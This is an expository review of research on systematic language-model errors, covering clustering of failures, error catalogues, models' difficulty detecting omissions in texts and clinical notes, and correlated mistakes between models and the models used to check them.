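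Huang and colleagues used 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks and found 19 clusters of failures for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 4 in the existing benchmark questions. In a comparison of OpenAI models on four benchmarks, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 75 percent of the questions, and its failures formed 16 clusters. GPT-5.2 failed 29 percent, in 5 clusters, one of which concerned hyperfine splitting, a specialised topic in spectroscopy.

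These percentages don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the program looks for questions they will get wrong. They also depend on which model writes the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31 percent of those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 56 percent of those written by the weaker Llama 3.3 70B, possibly because Llama wrote more faulty questions. Human reviewers judged that about 6 percent of the questions they checked had a wrong reference answer. If GPT-5.2's test had the same error rate, wrong reference answers could account for up to a fifth of its apparent failures.

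Huang and colleagues report the share of cases that belonged to no cluster for five models, and it ranged from 32 to 51 percent. Some of these cases may be random, and others may belong to patterns with too few examples. The clusters also depend partly on the clustering settings. The team tried a range of settings on four models. On average, two failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting did so under 55 to 82 percent of the settings, depending on the model. Huang and colleagues consider this stable, but for the model at the lower end, such pairs were separated in almost half of the settings on average.

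### Grouping tasks by who fails them

Saban's FailureScope groups tasks mainly by which models fail them, so a chemistry task and a programming task can count as similar. It starts from a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, showing which models passed each task. The main table covers 18 models and 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks. Saban kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model failed. The program adds a little information about each task's wording, clusters the rows and has GPT-5.4 name each cluster from five examples. This produced 25 clusters, most of which contain tasks from more than one benchmark.

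The clusters are poorly separated. The usual measure is the silhouette score. For a task whose average distance to its own cluster is a, and to the nearest other cluster b, it is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A score near 1 means that a task clearly belongs in its cluster, and one near 0 that it lies on the border between clusters. The average was 0.119, which Saban calls modest. One cluster held 278 tasks before the program split it in two. About 55 percent of the models' results were missing, and Saban filled each gap with that model's average.

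Saban defends the low score by shuffling the results within each column 1,000 times. No shuffled table scored as high as the real one. But he kept the same clusters throughout, and the program had formed them to fit the real table, so they would have fitted it better than a shuffled copy even if the original results had been random. A fair test would form new clusters for every shuffled table, but Saban avoided this because of the computing time. As with the 500 groups, the same data was used to find the pattern and to confirm it.

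For better evidence, Saban left one model out, built the clusters from the other 17 and used them to diagnose the missing model. Saban ranked the clusters by how much trouble they gave that model, using 50 tasks spread across them. The estimated ranking agreed with the true one at 0.81 on Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Fifty random tasks gave 0.34, and 50 tasks spread evenly over the benchmarks gave 0.64. This shows that the clusters partly carry over to a new model, although ranking clusters favours a method that samples from every cluster. The advantage disappeared with 100 tasks, when sampling across clusters gave 0.74 and sampling across benchmarks gave 0.76.

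A fault in the test can also look like a weakness shared by many models. Saban counted 453 tasks that all the leading models failed, out of 500 from MBPP, a collection of mostly basic Python exercises. In HumanEval, another set of short Python exercises, they all failed only 4 of 164. That gap looks much more like a scoring fault than an inability to program.

### Errors as short programs

When software can check an output automatically, researchers can write the pattern itself as code. Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, collect between 50 and 500 outputs from a model and run them through a checker, such as a compiler, which reports whether a program is valid. They sort the invalid outputs by error message. GPT-5.4-mini then writes short Python functions that should recognise the bad outputs while letting the good ones through,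 and the researchers discard functions that fail this test. One surviving filter for Qwen2.5-14B, which had to design drug-like molecules, is a single line:

```python
return smiles_prefix.count("C(=O)") >= 3
```

One filter rejects a molecule as soon as its written formula contains three carbonyl groups. It triggered on a quarter of the model's failed attempts. Another filter looks for three operations that don't exist in MLIR, a specialised programming language. It triggered on 35 percent of the errors that Qwen2.5-7B made in that language.

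A filter defines exactly which outputs it covers, unlike a description in English. But on average, a model's own filters missed 31 percent of invalid outputs in MLIR, 43 percent of invalid molecules, 17 percent of summaries that leaked private data and 31 percent of invalid outputs in TypeScript, another programming language. The lowest and highest rates were both in TypeScript, where the filters missed under 1 percent of Qwen2.5-1.5B's errors and 96 percent of Gemma 3 12B's. Gemma made so few errors that there were only 25 invalid examples to learn from.

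Filters can also block errors as the model writes, by making the model start again whenever a filter triggers. When Kim and colleagues tested this on new TypeScript tasks, the share of programs that compiled rose from 16 to 70 percent in one case. Blocking the main error can expose others. After the first round of filters for Qwen2.5-1.5B, one kind of syntax error fell from 260 in 500 programs to 7, but another rose from 23 to 51, so the researchers learned new filters from the new mistakes.

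A filter that works for one model can be wrong for another. In MLIR, filters caught 69 percent of the errors of the model they came from but only 24 percent of other models' errors. One TypeScript filter rejects any output that begins with blank space, because Qwen2.5-1.5B almost always writes nothing after it. Gemma often begins valid programs with a blank line, so the same filter rejects most of its output.

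### Catalogues of errors

The broadest approach is to collect failures from many models and sort them by type. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) sampled about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. For each failure, they gave the language model gpt-oss-120b the question, the wrong answer and, where available, a reference answer and other models' correct answers. The model listed what a correct solution requires, identified the first major mistake and gave it a short label. It later grouped the labels into 17 categories.

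The most common error, at 15.6 percent, was leaving out something the task required. Misreading the task came next at 11.5 percent, then faulty logic at 9.1 percent. (Another list in the paper, also described as sorted by frequency, puts faulty logic first.) On three benchmarks meant to test demanding reasoning or knowledge, about 44 percent of errors had little to do with reasoning and were closer to slips in calculation or counting. A low score on such a benchmark may therefore not reflect weak reasoning or knowledge.

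The labels are not very stable. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the instructions to gpt-oss-120b and checked 100 cases by hand. In 25 of them, the new label was for a different error. In another check, a second model was given the assigned category and a random one, and it chose the assigned one 92 percent of the time. This test is easy because a random category will usually fit the error poorly.

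The analysis also tends to assume that the reference answer is right. One exam question asks which Soviet foreign policy decision is best supported by a speech in which Stalin warns against falling behind. The answer key lists the Warsaw Pact, but DeepSeek-V3 chose the launch of Sputnik. The catalogue treats this choice as a misreading of the passage, though a historian might well defend either answer.

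Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, warn against confusing the categories researchers choose with the underlying ways models fail. The number 17 depends partly on how finely researchers sort the failures, and the instructions to gpt-oss-120b set a maximum number of categories. Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that new kinds of failure rapidly become harder to find. If the number of known kinds grows with the logarithm of the number of failures examined, as they assume, finding ten more could require examining about 220 times as many failures. They base this estimate on the sizes of existing catalogues, and nobody has yet measured the growth within a single field of use.

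A catalogue also describes mistakes without identifying which kinds of question will produce them. "Faulty logic" isn't a class of inputs, so researchers can't collect 40 new examples of it and test the model again. To establish it as a systematic error in the strict sense, they have to find the kind of question that causes it.

### Does knowing a pattern help people?

An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues found that teaching people the failure patterns of GPT-3.5 Turbo did not improve their scores on MMLU questions they answered with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues suspected that scores were the wrong measure, since a person may know that the model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it alone. They asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions. They then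 taught the participants the patterns from the earlier study and asked about the same questions again.

Eighteen of the 20 people became better at predicting when the model would fail. The effect was large for a study of this kind (Cohen's d of 0.88, p = 0.0009), and people without graduate training in computer science improved more than the others. But everyone saw the same questions twice, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The study also doesn't show how well people would do on new questions.

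The lessons also made participants less accurate on some subjects. Accuracy rose from 13 to 87 percent on questions about global facts, but fell from 50 to 8 percent on machine learning and from 64 to 12 percent on moral scenarios. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly match them. Even after the lesson, some participants' accuracy was as low as 25 percent.

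## Why do models overlook what is absent?

The most common error in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' catalogue was leaving out something the task required. Language models are also poor at noticing when someone else has left something out. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a text and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. For example, if the original contains the numbers 117, 121, 125, 129, 133 and 137 and the copy omits only 121, the right answer is 121.

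The benchmark has 4,302 tasks of this kind in three domains: poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, sequences of numbers, and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The researchers removed about a tenth of the lines. For poems, the prompt describes a student reciting from memory who may have skipped some lines. A task averages 5,000 tokens, including both versions of the text, which is well within these models' input limits.

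A model could find every missing line by copying out the entire poem, so the score also has to penalise wrong answers. F1 combines precision P, the share of listed lines that really are missing, with recall R, the share of missing lines that the model lists:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Copying out a poem that lacks a tenth of its lines gives a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.1, and so an F1 of 0.18. These are the scores, in percent, of eight of the 14 models:

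| Model | Average | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 71.2 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 69.6 | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| o3-mini | 60.7 | 65.0 | 78.1 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 |
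| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

The best average among the 14 models was 71.2, and none scored above 40 on pull requests. Mixtral, which came last, has a perfect score at this length on the "needle in a haystack" test, where a model must find one out-of-place statement in a long text.

These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The prompts also ask for a direct answer, although a few lines of Python solve the task:

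```python
i = 0
for line in original:
    if i < len(copy) and line == copy[i]:
        i += 1
    else:
        print(line)
```

The program moves to the next line of the copy only when the two lines match, and it prints every line of the original that has no match. A model that can run code would only need to write a similar program.

Three of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, did far better when Fu and colleagues scattered lines from a Harry Potter dataset through the text instead of removing lines. They scored about 99.5 percent on poems and at least 86.2 percent on pull requests. The comparison is a little unfair, because a sentence about Hogwarts stands out in an old poem even to someone who has never seen the original, whereas a missing line may become obvious only when one compares the two versions. Inserting lines by the same poet would have been a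 closer match.

When the researchers varied the share of missing lines between zero and a half, models did worse on texts with fewer omissions. The researchers attribute this to the longer unbroken gaps that a higher share leaves, since a model that has started copying out missing lines can carry on until it reaches one that is still there. Part of the effect may also come from the scoring. A model that always finds 70 percent of the missing lines and wrongly lists 5 percent of the others would have an F1 of 0.80 on a 100-line poem with 50 lines missing, but only 0.53 with five missing, because false alarms would make up more of its answer.

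Letting a model think first helped somewhat. Gemini's average rose from 63.6 to 71.2 and Claude's from 66.9 to 69.6, but thinking used about 8,000 extra tokens per task. Gemini's thinking was on average 5.7 times as long as the original document, and Fu and colleagues suspect that such models recopy the document to find the gaps.

### Is attention to blame?

Fu and colleagues suspect that the transformer's attention mechanism is the cause. A deleted line has no tokens in the copy, and so no keys for an attention head to match with its query.

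To test this idea, they marked each removal with the words "missing line" in angle brackets. The average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. Using a row of ten underscores instead also helped, but less.

However, the lack of a key in the copy doesn't make the task impossible for a transformer, because the original is also in the context and still contains the missing line with all its keys. In principle, attention could find the line in a few steps. At 125 in the copy, one head retrieves the number before it, 117. Another head finds 117 in the original and retrieves the number that follows it there, 121, much as induction heads do when they continue a repeated pattern. Since 121 and 125 differ, 121 is missing from the copy.

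Attention may still make a missing line harder to detect. Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so a head that searches the copy for a missing line has to attend to something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the copy has five lines, and that a matching line scores 4 and any other line scores 0. If one line matches, it gets a weight of 0.93, and the head passes on mostly that line's content. If none matches, each line gets 0.2, and the head passes on a blend of all five. The network would have to learn that such a blend means "not found", which is a weaker signal than a match.

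The placeholder experiment can't show whether this happens, because a placeholder gives the head a key but also removes the need to compare the texts. The model can look for the marker, read the line before it and look up what follows that line in the original. This would be easier for any reader, whether or not it used attention. Even with the markers, GPT-4.1-mini reached only 52.1, and the best score on pull requests was 64.9, so the models must also have made errors of another kind.

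The position of the instructions also made a difference. When they came after the two texts instead of before, Claude's score on a set of poems fell from 78.8 to 66.1. The gaps were the same in both cases, so missing keys alone can't explain the drop. Perhaps a model that receives the instructions first can start comparing as it processes the copy. Fu and colleagues call their explanation an initial hypothesis. They didn't trace the attention patterns or test models without attention, both of which could reveal more.

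### Working out what should be there

In practice, a reviewer rarely has an intact copy of the text, so they have to work out what a report should contain before they can check it for omissions.

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which turn a consultation into a clinical note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of the errors in such notes. The usual safeguard is a second language model, called a judge, that checks the note against the transcript. To test these judges, the team listed the facts in each transcript and corrected the note until it covered the list. They then made versions with a single error each. In the main set, 293 versions lacked a fact and 202 contained an added or altered one.

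The eight judge designs differed in whether the prompt asked about completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The main measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below the intact one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. In practice, a judge has no intact note to compare with. Without one, the design that did best on pairs flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of the complete ones, which is hardly better than chance.

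A judge can check a false statement in a note, but when the note omits a fact, asking "is anything missing?" doesn't direct the judge to anything specific. Fox and colleagues therefore divided the task. One model lists the facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note. A judge then decides whether the note contains each fact. On 151 held-out pairs, this method scored 0.786 on omissions, while the best ordinary design scored between 0.53 and 0.65.

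About a third of the improvement came from having a list of facts, and the rest from having to give a separate verdict on each one. When an ordinary judge received the list but still gave a single overall score, its result rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Letting the ordinary judge reason at length raised its score to 0.670, but its score on added and altered content rose too, so the difference between the two kinds of error remained.

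The improvement leaves most omissions undetected. One rule flags a note if it lacks any fact that the system has graded as critical. It caught 24.6 percent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the complete ones. A single prompt that told the model to list the facts first, and gave it plenty of room to reason, caught 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent. When a fact was missing from its proper place but still mentioned elsewhere in the note, the rule caught none of the 57 cases and the prompt caught four. Such notes are arguably still incomplete, because the remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading, where a busy doctor could miss it.

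The two methods flagged 22 and 44 percent of the real notes from commercial scribes in which earlier checks had found nothing wrong. Some of these flags may have been correct, since the earlier checks could also have missed omissions.

Fox and colleagues built their test by listing facts from transcripts, which is also the method they recommend, so the test might favour it. They answer that a cruder fact-listing method with entirely different prompts scored 0.801. They also showed a doctor ten notes on which the fact-by-fact method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which judge had given which verdict. The doctor sided with the fact-by-fact method all ten times. In one case the ordinary judge had passed a note that left out an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. But ten notes is a small sample, and the doctor was a co-author of the paper.

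Part of the difficulty is logical, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. If an answer key is meant to list every English word with a certain meaning, a reviewer can find a wrong entry by checking each word on the list, but to find a missing one has to think of it first, which is part of the author's job. When the researchers planted both kinds of error in such keys, Qwen2.5-7B caught 71 percent of the wrong words and 10 percent of the missing ones. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B recovered 37.5 percent of the missing words, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions to each key that was already complete.

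The asymmetry persisted when the reviewer didn't have to come up with the missing items itself. GPT-5.1 saw 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter" and a list of the words that supposedly fit the rule, so it could have found any omission by checking the 15 words. It caught 94 percent of the wrong entries and 64 percent of the omissions, but it also proposed removals from 64 percent of the correct lists and additions to 54 percent of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 points for wrong entries and 9 for omissions, and the 9 could be due to chance.

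When Chen and colleagues asked models to produce such lists themselves, the scores depended heavily on the method. Qwen2.5-14B had an F1 of 0.475 when it listed the matching words directly, 0.761 when it judged one word at a time, and 0.999 when it wrote the rule as a Python function that the researchers then ran on the words. GPT-5.1 improved from 0.673 to 0.976 when it could reason before answering. So these models could state the rule but failed to apply it to every word in a single pass. Finding the missing lines in AbsenceBench also follows a simple rule, so writing code would probably help there too, though Chen and colleagues didn't test this. It would help less with clinical notes, because no short rule defines which facts a note needs.

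Models also seem to overlook missing steps in an argument, but the evidence for this is weaker. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a required step from worked solutions to maths problems and asked four fairly small models whether the answer followed. They approved between 78 and 99 percent of these solutions. Madiraju notes that approval is defensible when a reader can infer the missing step, because the question was whether the answer follows, not whether the solution shows every step. One of the models also approved nearly everything it was given. The most useful comparison comes from the largest model, which has 26 billion weights. It rejected 29 percent of solutions that contained an invented fact but under 5 percent of those with a deleted step.

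### Leaving out a finding

Sometimes a model's answer omits information that is in the input and that the model is able to find. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 descriptions of radiology cases. Each includes a lung nodule and a more dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air compresses the lung and heart. When prompted for all significant findings, four models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When prompted for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8 percent of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent.

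Shin calls this the inattentional gap. For a model m and a case i, it is

$$IG_{m,i} = R^{\text{open}}_{m,i} - R^{\text{task}}_{m,i}$$

where R is 1 if the model reports the finding and 0 if it doesn't, first under the open instruction and then under the narrow one. The average includes only cases in which the model reported the finding under the open instruction, so a lack of ability can't explain the gap.

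When given a stricter prompt to report the nodule and mention nothing else, all four models left out the tension pneumothorax every time. This is poor evidence of an oversight, because they were following the instruction. Shin replies that people in experiments on inattentional blindness also miss things because of an instruction, such as to count the passes in a basketball game. But nobody tells those people not to mention anything else. The ordinary request for a work-up is better evidence, since any doctor who asks about a nodule would want to know about a tension pneumothorax.

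Answer length seems to matter. When the prompt asked one narrow question about the nodule, answers averaged 189 characters and hardly ever mentioned the danger. When it asked three questions, answers averaged 1,046 characters and Haiku mentioned the danger in 88 percent of cases, but the two OpenAI models still never did. Newer and larger models weren't reliably better. GPT-5 omitted the danger in every valid answer to the narrow prompts, although only nine cases were usable for the work-up. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the danger at least 83 percent of the time, even when the prompt told it not to.

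Shin also gave Sonnet 4.6 the original description and GPT-4o-mini's report, and asked it to look for critical omissions. Sonnet recovered the dangerous finding in all 24 cases that contained one, and raised a false alarm in three of the 24 that did not. The judges that checked clinical notes did poorly, but their task was different. Shin's cases come from templates with one obvious, life-threatening omission, whereas a consultation contains dozens of facts, many of which a note could reasonably leave out.

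### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

A model may also notice that information is missing and answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that lacked a necessary fact. The right response is to abstain by explaining that the question can't be answered as it stands. Leading models abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 percent of these questions, although they did well on questions that had an answer. In some cases the model identified the missing fact in its reasoning, then assumed a value for it and gave a definite answer.

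The team then used reinforcement learning to train two models on questions of this kind. One of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, abstained on 21.1 percent of the questions before training and 63.6 percent after. But its reasoning mentioned the gap in 77.8 percent, so it recognised the problem and still answered on at least 14 percent of the questions. A language model read the reasoning to judge whether it showed recognition of the gap, and the researchers checked these judgements against human labels.

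Gu and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to state whether a problem is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it isn't. Training rewards abstaining when information is missing and penalises it when the question is answerable, since otherwise the model could succeed by refusing everything. They report that after this training the model abstained in nearly every case where it had recognised that information was missing.

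Models are also more likely to answer if the question contains something they can calculate with. In one of Madiraju's examples, a maths problem contains no prices. When asked "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?", a model replied that there was no financial information. When the question instead began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42. Across four models, such additions lowered the share of responses that pointed out the problem with the question by 8 to 30 percentage points.

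Accepting the price isn't necessarily a mistake, because a user who writes "given that" may be asking what would follow. Madiraju acknowledges this, and no prompt in the main experiment told the models to rely only on the original problem. Accepting an extra premise is riskier when it comes from a search result or another program, whose output the model shouldn't simply take as given.

### Do people overlook omissions too?

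Fox and colleagues didn't test people, but they cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the planted factual errors. This suggests that people miss many errors but aren't especially prone to missing omissions. However, the doctors had no source document to check against, which probably made the factual errors harder to catch and could have hidden a difference between the two kinds of error. In another study, clinicians who did have the source found about half of the omissions. A fair comparison would give doctors and models the same notes and transcripts, with both kinds of error.

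There is much better evidence that people miss things when they have a narrow task. Shin cites a well-known experiment in which 83 percent of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla on it. In a version for models, Shin asked them to count pairs of ribs on chest images with a yellow star pasted onto them. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When the prompt asked for a description of everything in the image, all four mentioned it in at least 79 percent of cases.

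The model and the radiologists may behave alike for different reasons. Many of the radiologists looked straight at the gorilla and still didn't report it, which researchers usually explain by the limits of human attention. A model that doesn't mention the star may have failed to register it, or may have registered it and treated it as irrelevant to counting ribs. The answer looks the same either way, so researchers would have to examine the model's activations to find out which happened.

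## Which mistakes do different models share, and why?

When Sonnet 4.6 checked GPT-4o-mini's radiology reports, it caught every dangerous finding the reports had left out. A second model can catch the first model's mistakes only if it doesn't make them too. Developers now use language models to grade, filter and supervise the output of other models, and they often choose a checker from a different company, hoping it will fail on different questions.

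In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. They left out the other questions because two good models will agree on most of them anyway. On Helm, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they agreed 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent for random choice.

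Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If two models independently chose among three wrong options with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, they would agree 46 percent of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). Part of the excess agreement may therefore arise only because exam writers are good at inventing plausible wrong answers.

Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. A different company name doesn't always mean a very different model. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

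Models also make similar errors when they forecast events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model gave the probability of an event, and its error was that probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes. Spiro flagged 27.1 percent of the questions as likely leaks because all three models gave the right answer with extreme confidence. Without these questions, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before. However, this filter misses leaks that reached only one or two of the models.

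The correlations also exaggerate how much the models have in common. Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would be off by the same amount each time. Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these questions. All three models did share a clear bias toward "yes", overestimating its chance by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

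### When two models accept the same false claim

If a model and its checker make the same mistake, nobody gets a warning. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement, the event that two models both accept the same false claim. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The rate of false agreement is then

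$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The product $p_1p_2$ is the overlap we would expect by chance, and the rest comes from the correlation. Suppose one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and the other 5 percent. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5 percent. With a correlation of 0.3 this becomes

$$0.005 + 0.3 \times \sqrt{0.09 \times 0.0475} \approx 0.025$$

or about 2.5 percent, five times as much. It can never exceed 5 percent, because the better model accepts no more than that. At 2.5 percent, the weaker model would object to only half of the better model's errors, compared with nine in ten if the errors were independent.

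Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion weights, on five collections of true and false claims. They compared the models' yes-or-no answers with truth probes, which use a model's activations to classify claims as true or false. After they adjusted the answers so that both methods accepted the same number of claims, false agreement was 13.3 percent for the answers and 9.1 percent for one type of probe. The probes did better because they were more accurate, although their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers (0.28 against 0.25).

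Choosing the second model from another family helped little. With the same type of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but false agreement only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Two of the families had only one model each, both fairly inaccurate, which put cross-family pairs at a disadvantage. Without those two families, false agreement no longer rose with the second type of probe, but it didn't fall either.

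This follows from the formula. If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing one model's error rate from 20 to 15 percent has about the same effect. A checker from another family is therefore no better than one from the same family if it is even moderately less accurate. Individual pairs in the study ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so it makes more sense to test a particular pair than to judge it by the models' families.

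Testing two models for shared errors normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without this knowledge. They give both models two claims of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims is wrong about one of them, so if both models do this, they share an error. The fraction of claim pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on false agreement. The paper calls this bound the consistency floor.

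In the example, two models judge 100 such pairs. Both accept the false claim in ten pairs, so false agreement is 10 percent. In six of those ten they also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6 percent. In the other four they reject the true claim. Without the right answers, those four look the same as pairs where both models accept only the true claim.

After the researchers corrected for a general tendency to say yes, the floor detected 30 to 78 percent of the false agreement in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. It works worst for models that rarely contradict themselves, because it can't detect shared errors that produce no contradictions. It also requires pairs of truly complementary claims, which may be hard to produce outside a benchmark.

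Similar problems arise when one model grades others. Kim and colleagues found that the grading model overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

Models might fail together simply because some questions are ambiguous. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with 1,000 questions that 100 people each had answered. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority's answer counted as correct. Nine models from seven families all got 51 of the questions wrong, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

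$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

where k is the number of models and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation. A majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the questions, while the best single model reached 71.8. Nine independent voters of the same quality would have reached about 94.

Kohli then sorted the questions by how much people disagreed about them. Disagreement explained only 6.8 percent of the shortfall, or 13.5 percent with a finer sorting, and no more than about a third in two further datasets. Ambiguity to people is therefore only a small part of the cause here, although a question can be hard for models without dividing people. The models also shared a tendency to see a contradiction where most people saw none, which accounted for about half of their mistakes when all nine were wrong.

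Wrong answer keys are harder to rule out as a cause of shared errors on leaderboards. If the key is wrong, good models will tend to choose the right answer, and the leaderboard will count this as a shared error. Suppose 5 percent of questions have a faulty key, and two models always agree on these but agree on only 45 percent of the other questions they both get wrong. Two weak models that are both marked wrong on the same 30 percent of questions will agree on 54 percent of them. Two strong models that are both marked wrong on the same 10 percent will agree on 72.5 percent of them, because half of those questions have faulty keys. This could explain part of the finding that accurate models agree more.

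Labelling mistakes can't explain all shared errors. One of Gorbett and colleagues' datasets consists of simple, curated statements with almost no labelling mistakes, and the models' answers still had an error correlation of 0.28.

### Favourite letters and lucky guesses

The format of a test can also create shared errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models got right or wrong together, beyond what their overall ability would predict. The strongest pattern followed the letter of the correct option, so such groups don't necessarily indicate a common gap in knowledge. Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, answered "A" 81 percent of the time, so it appeared to know the answer when "A" was correct.

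Ali showed this by moving the options to different letters. The pattern moved with the letters and barely followed the questions. Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four arrangements, which has at most a 1 in 256 chance of happening by guessing. The remaining pattern was borderline statistically significant and depended on a few models, including two pairs of near-identical ones.

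Shared random numbers had a similar effect when Ali tested a single model repeatedly. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers a program uses. If all the questions in one run use the same seed, a random number that favours "B" in one answer may favour it in many others. Ali detected no such pattern in any of 12 runs when each answer had its own seed.

These results are a reason to read leaderboards with caution, but they don't overturn the evidence for shared errors. Ali studied which questions the same models tend to get right, while Kim and colleagues studied which wrong answer two models choose. The test could also miss a real gap in knowledge. When Ali simulated a second skill half as strong as general ability, the test detected it only about a fifth of the time.

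Multiple choice can also hide shared failures. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. With options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, ten questions, or 12.7 percent (95 percent interval 6.2 to 22.0), were missed by every model. With enough models, at least one is almost certain to guess the right letter. If 52 models guessed at random on a four-option question, the chance that all of them would miss it is less than one in a million.

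Chen also tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 open-ended maths problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Some problems therefore seem to make all the models fail, but with only 17 cases, a few wrong answer keys or grading mistakes would make a large difference.

### Common text and common training

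Most companies train their models on much the same web text, which may be why different models share some mistakes. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compares 12,000 answers about the world's writing systems from four model families. It finds that the models err in the same directions and attributes this to the shared web text. But the models also have similar training methods, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

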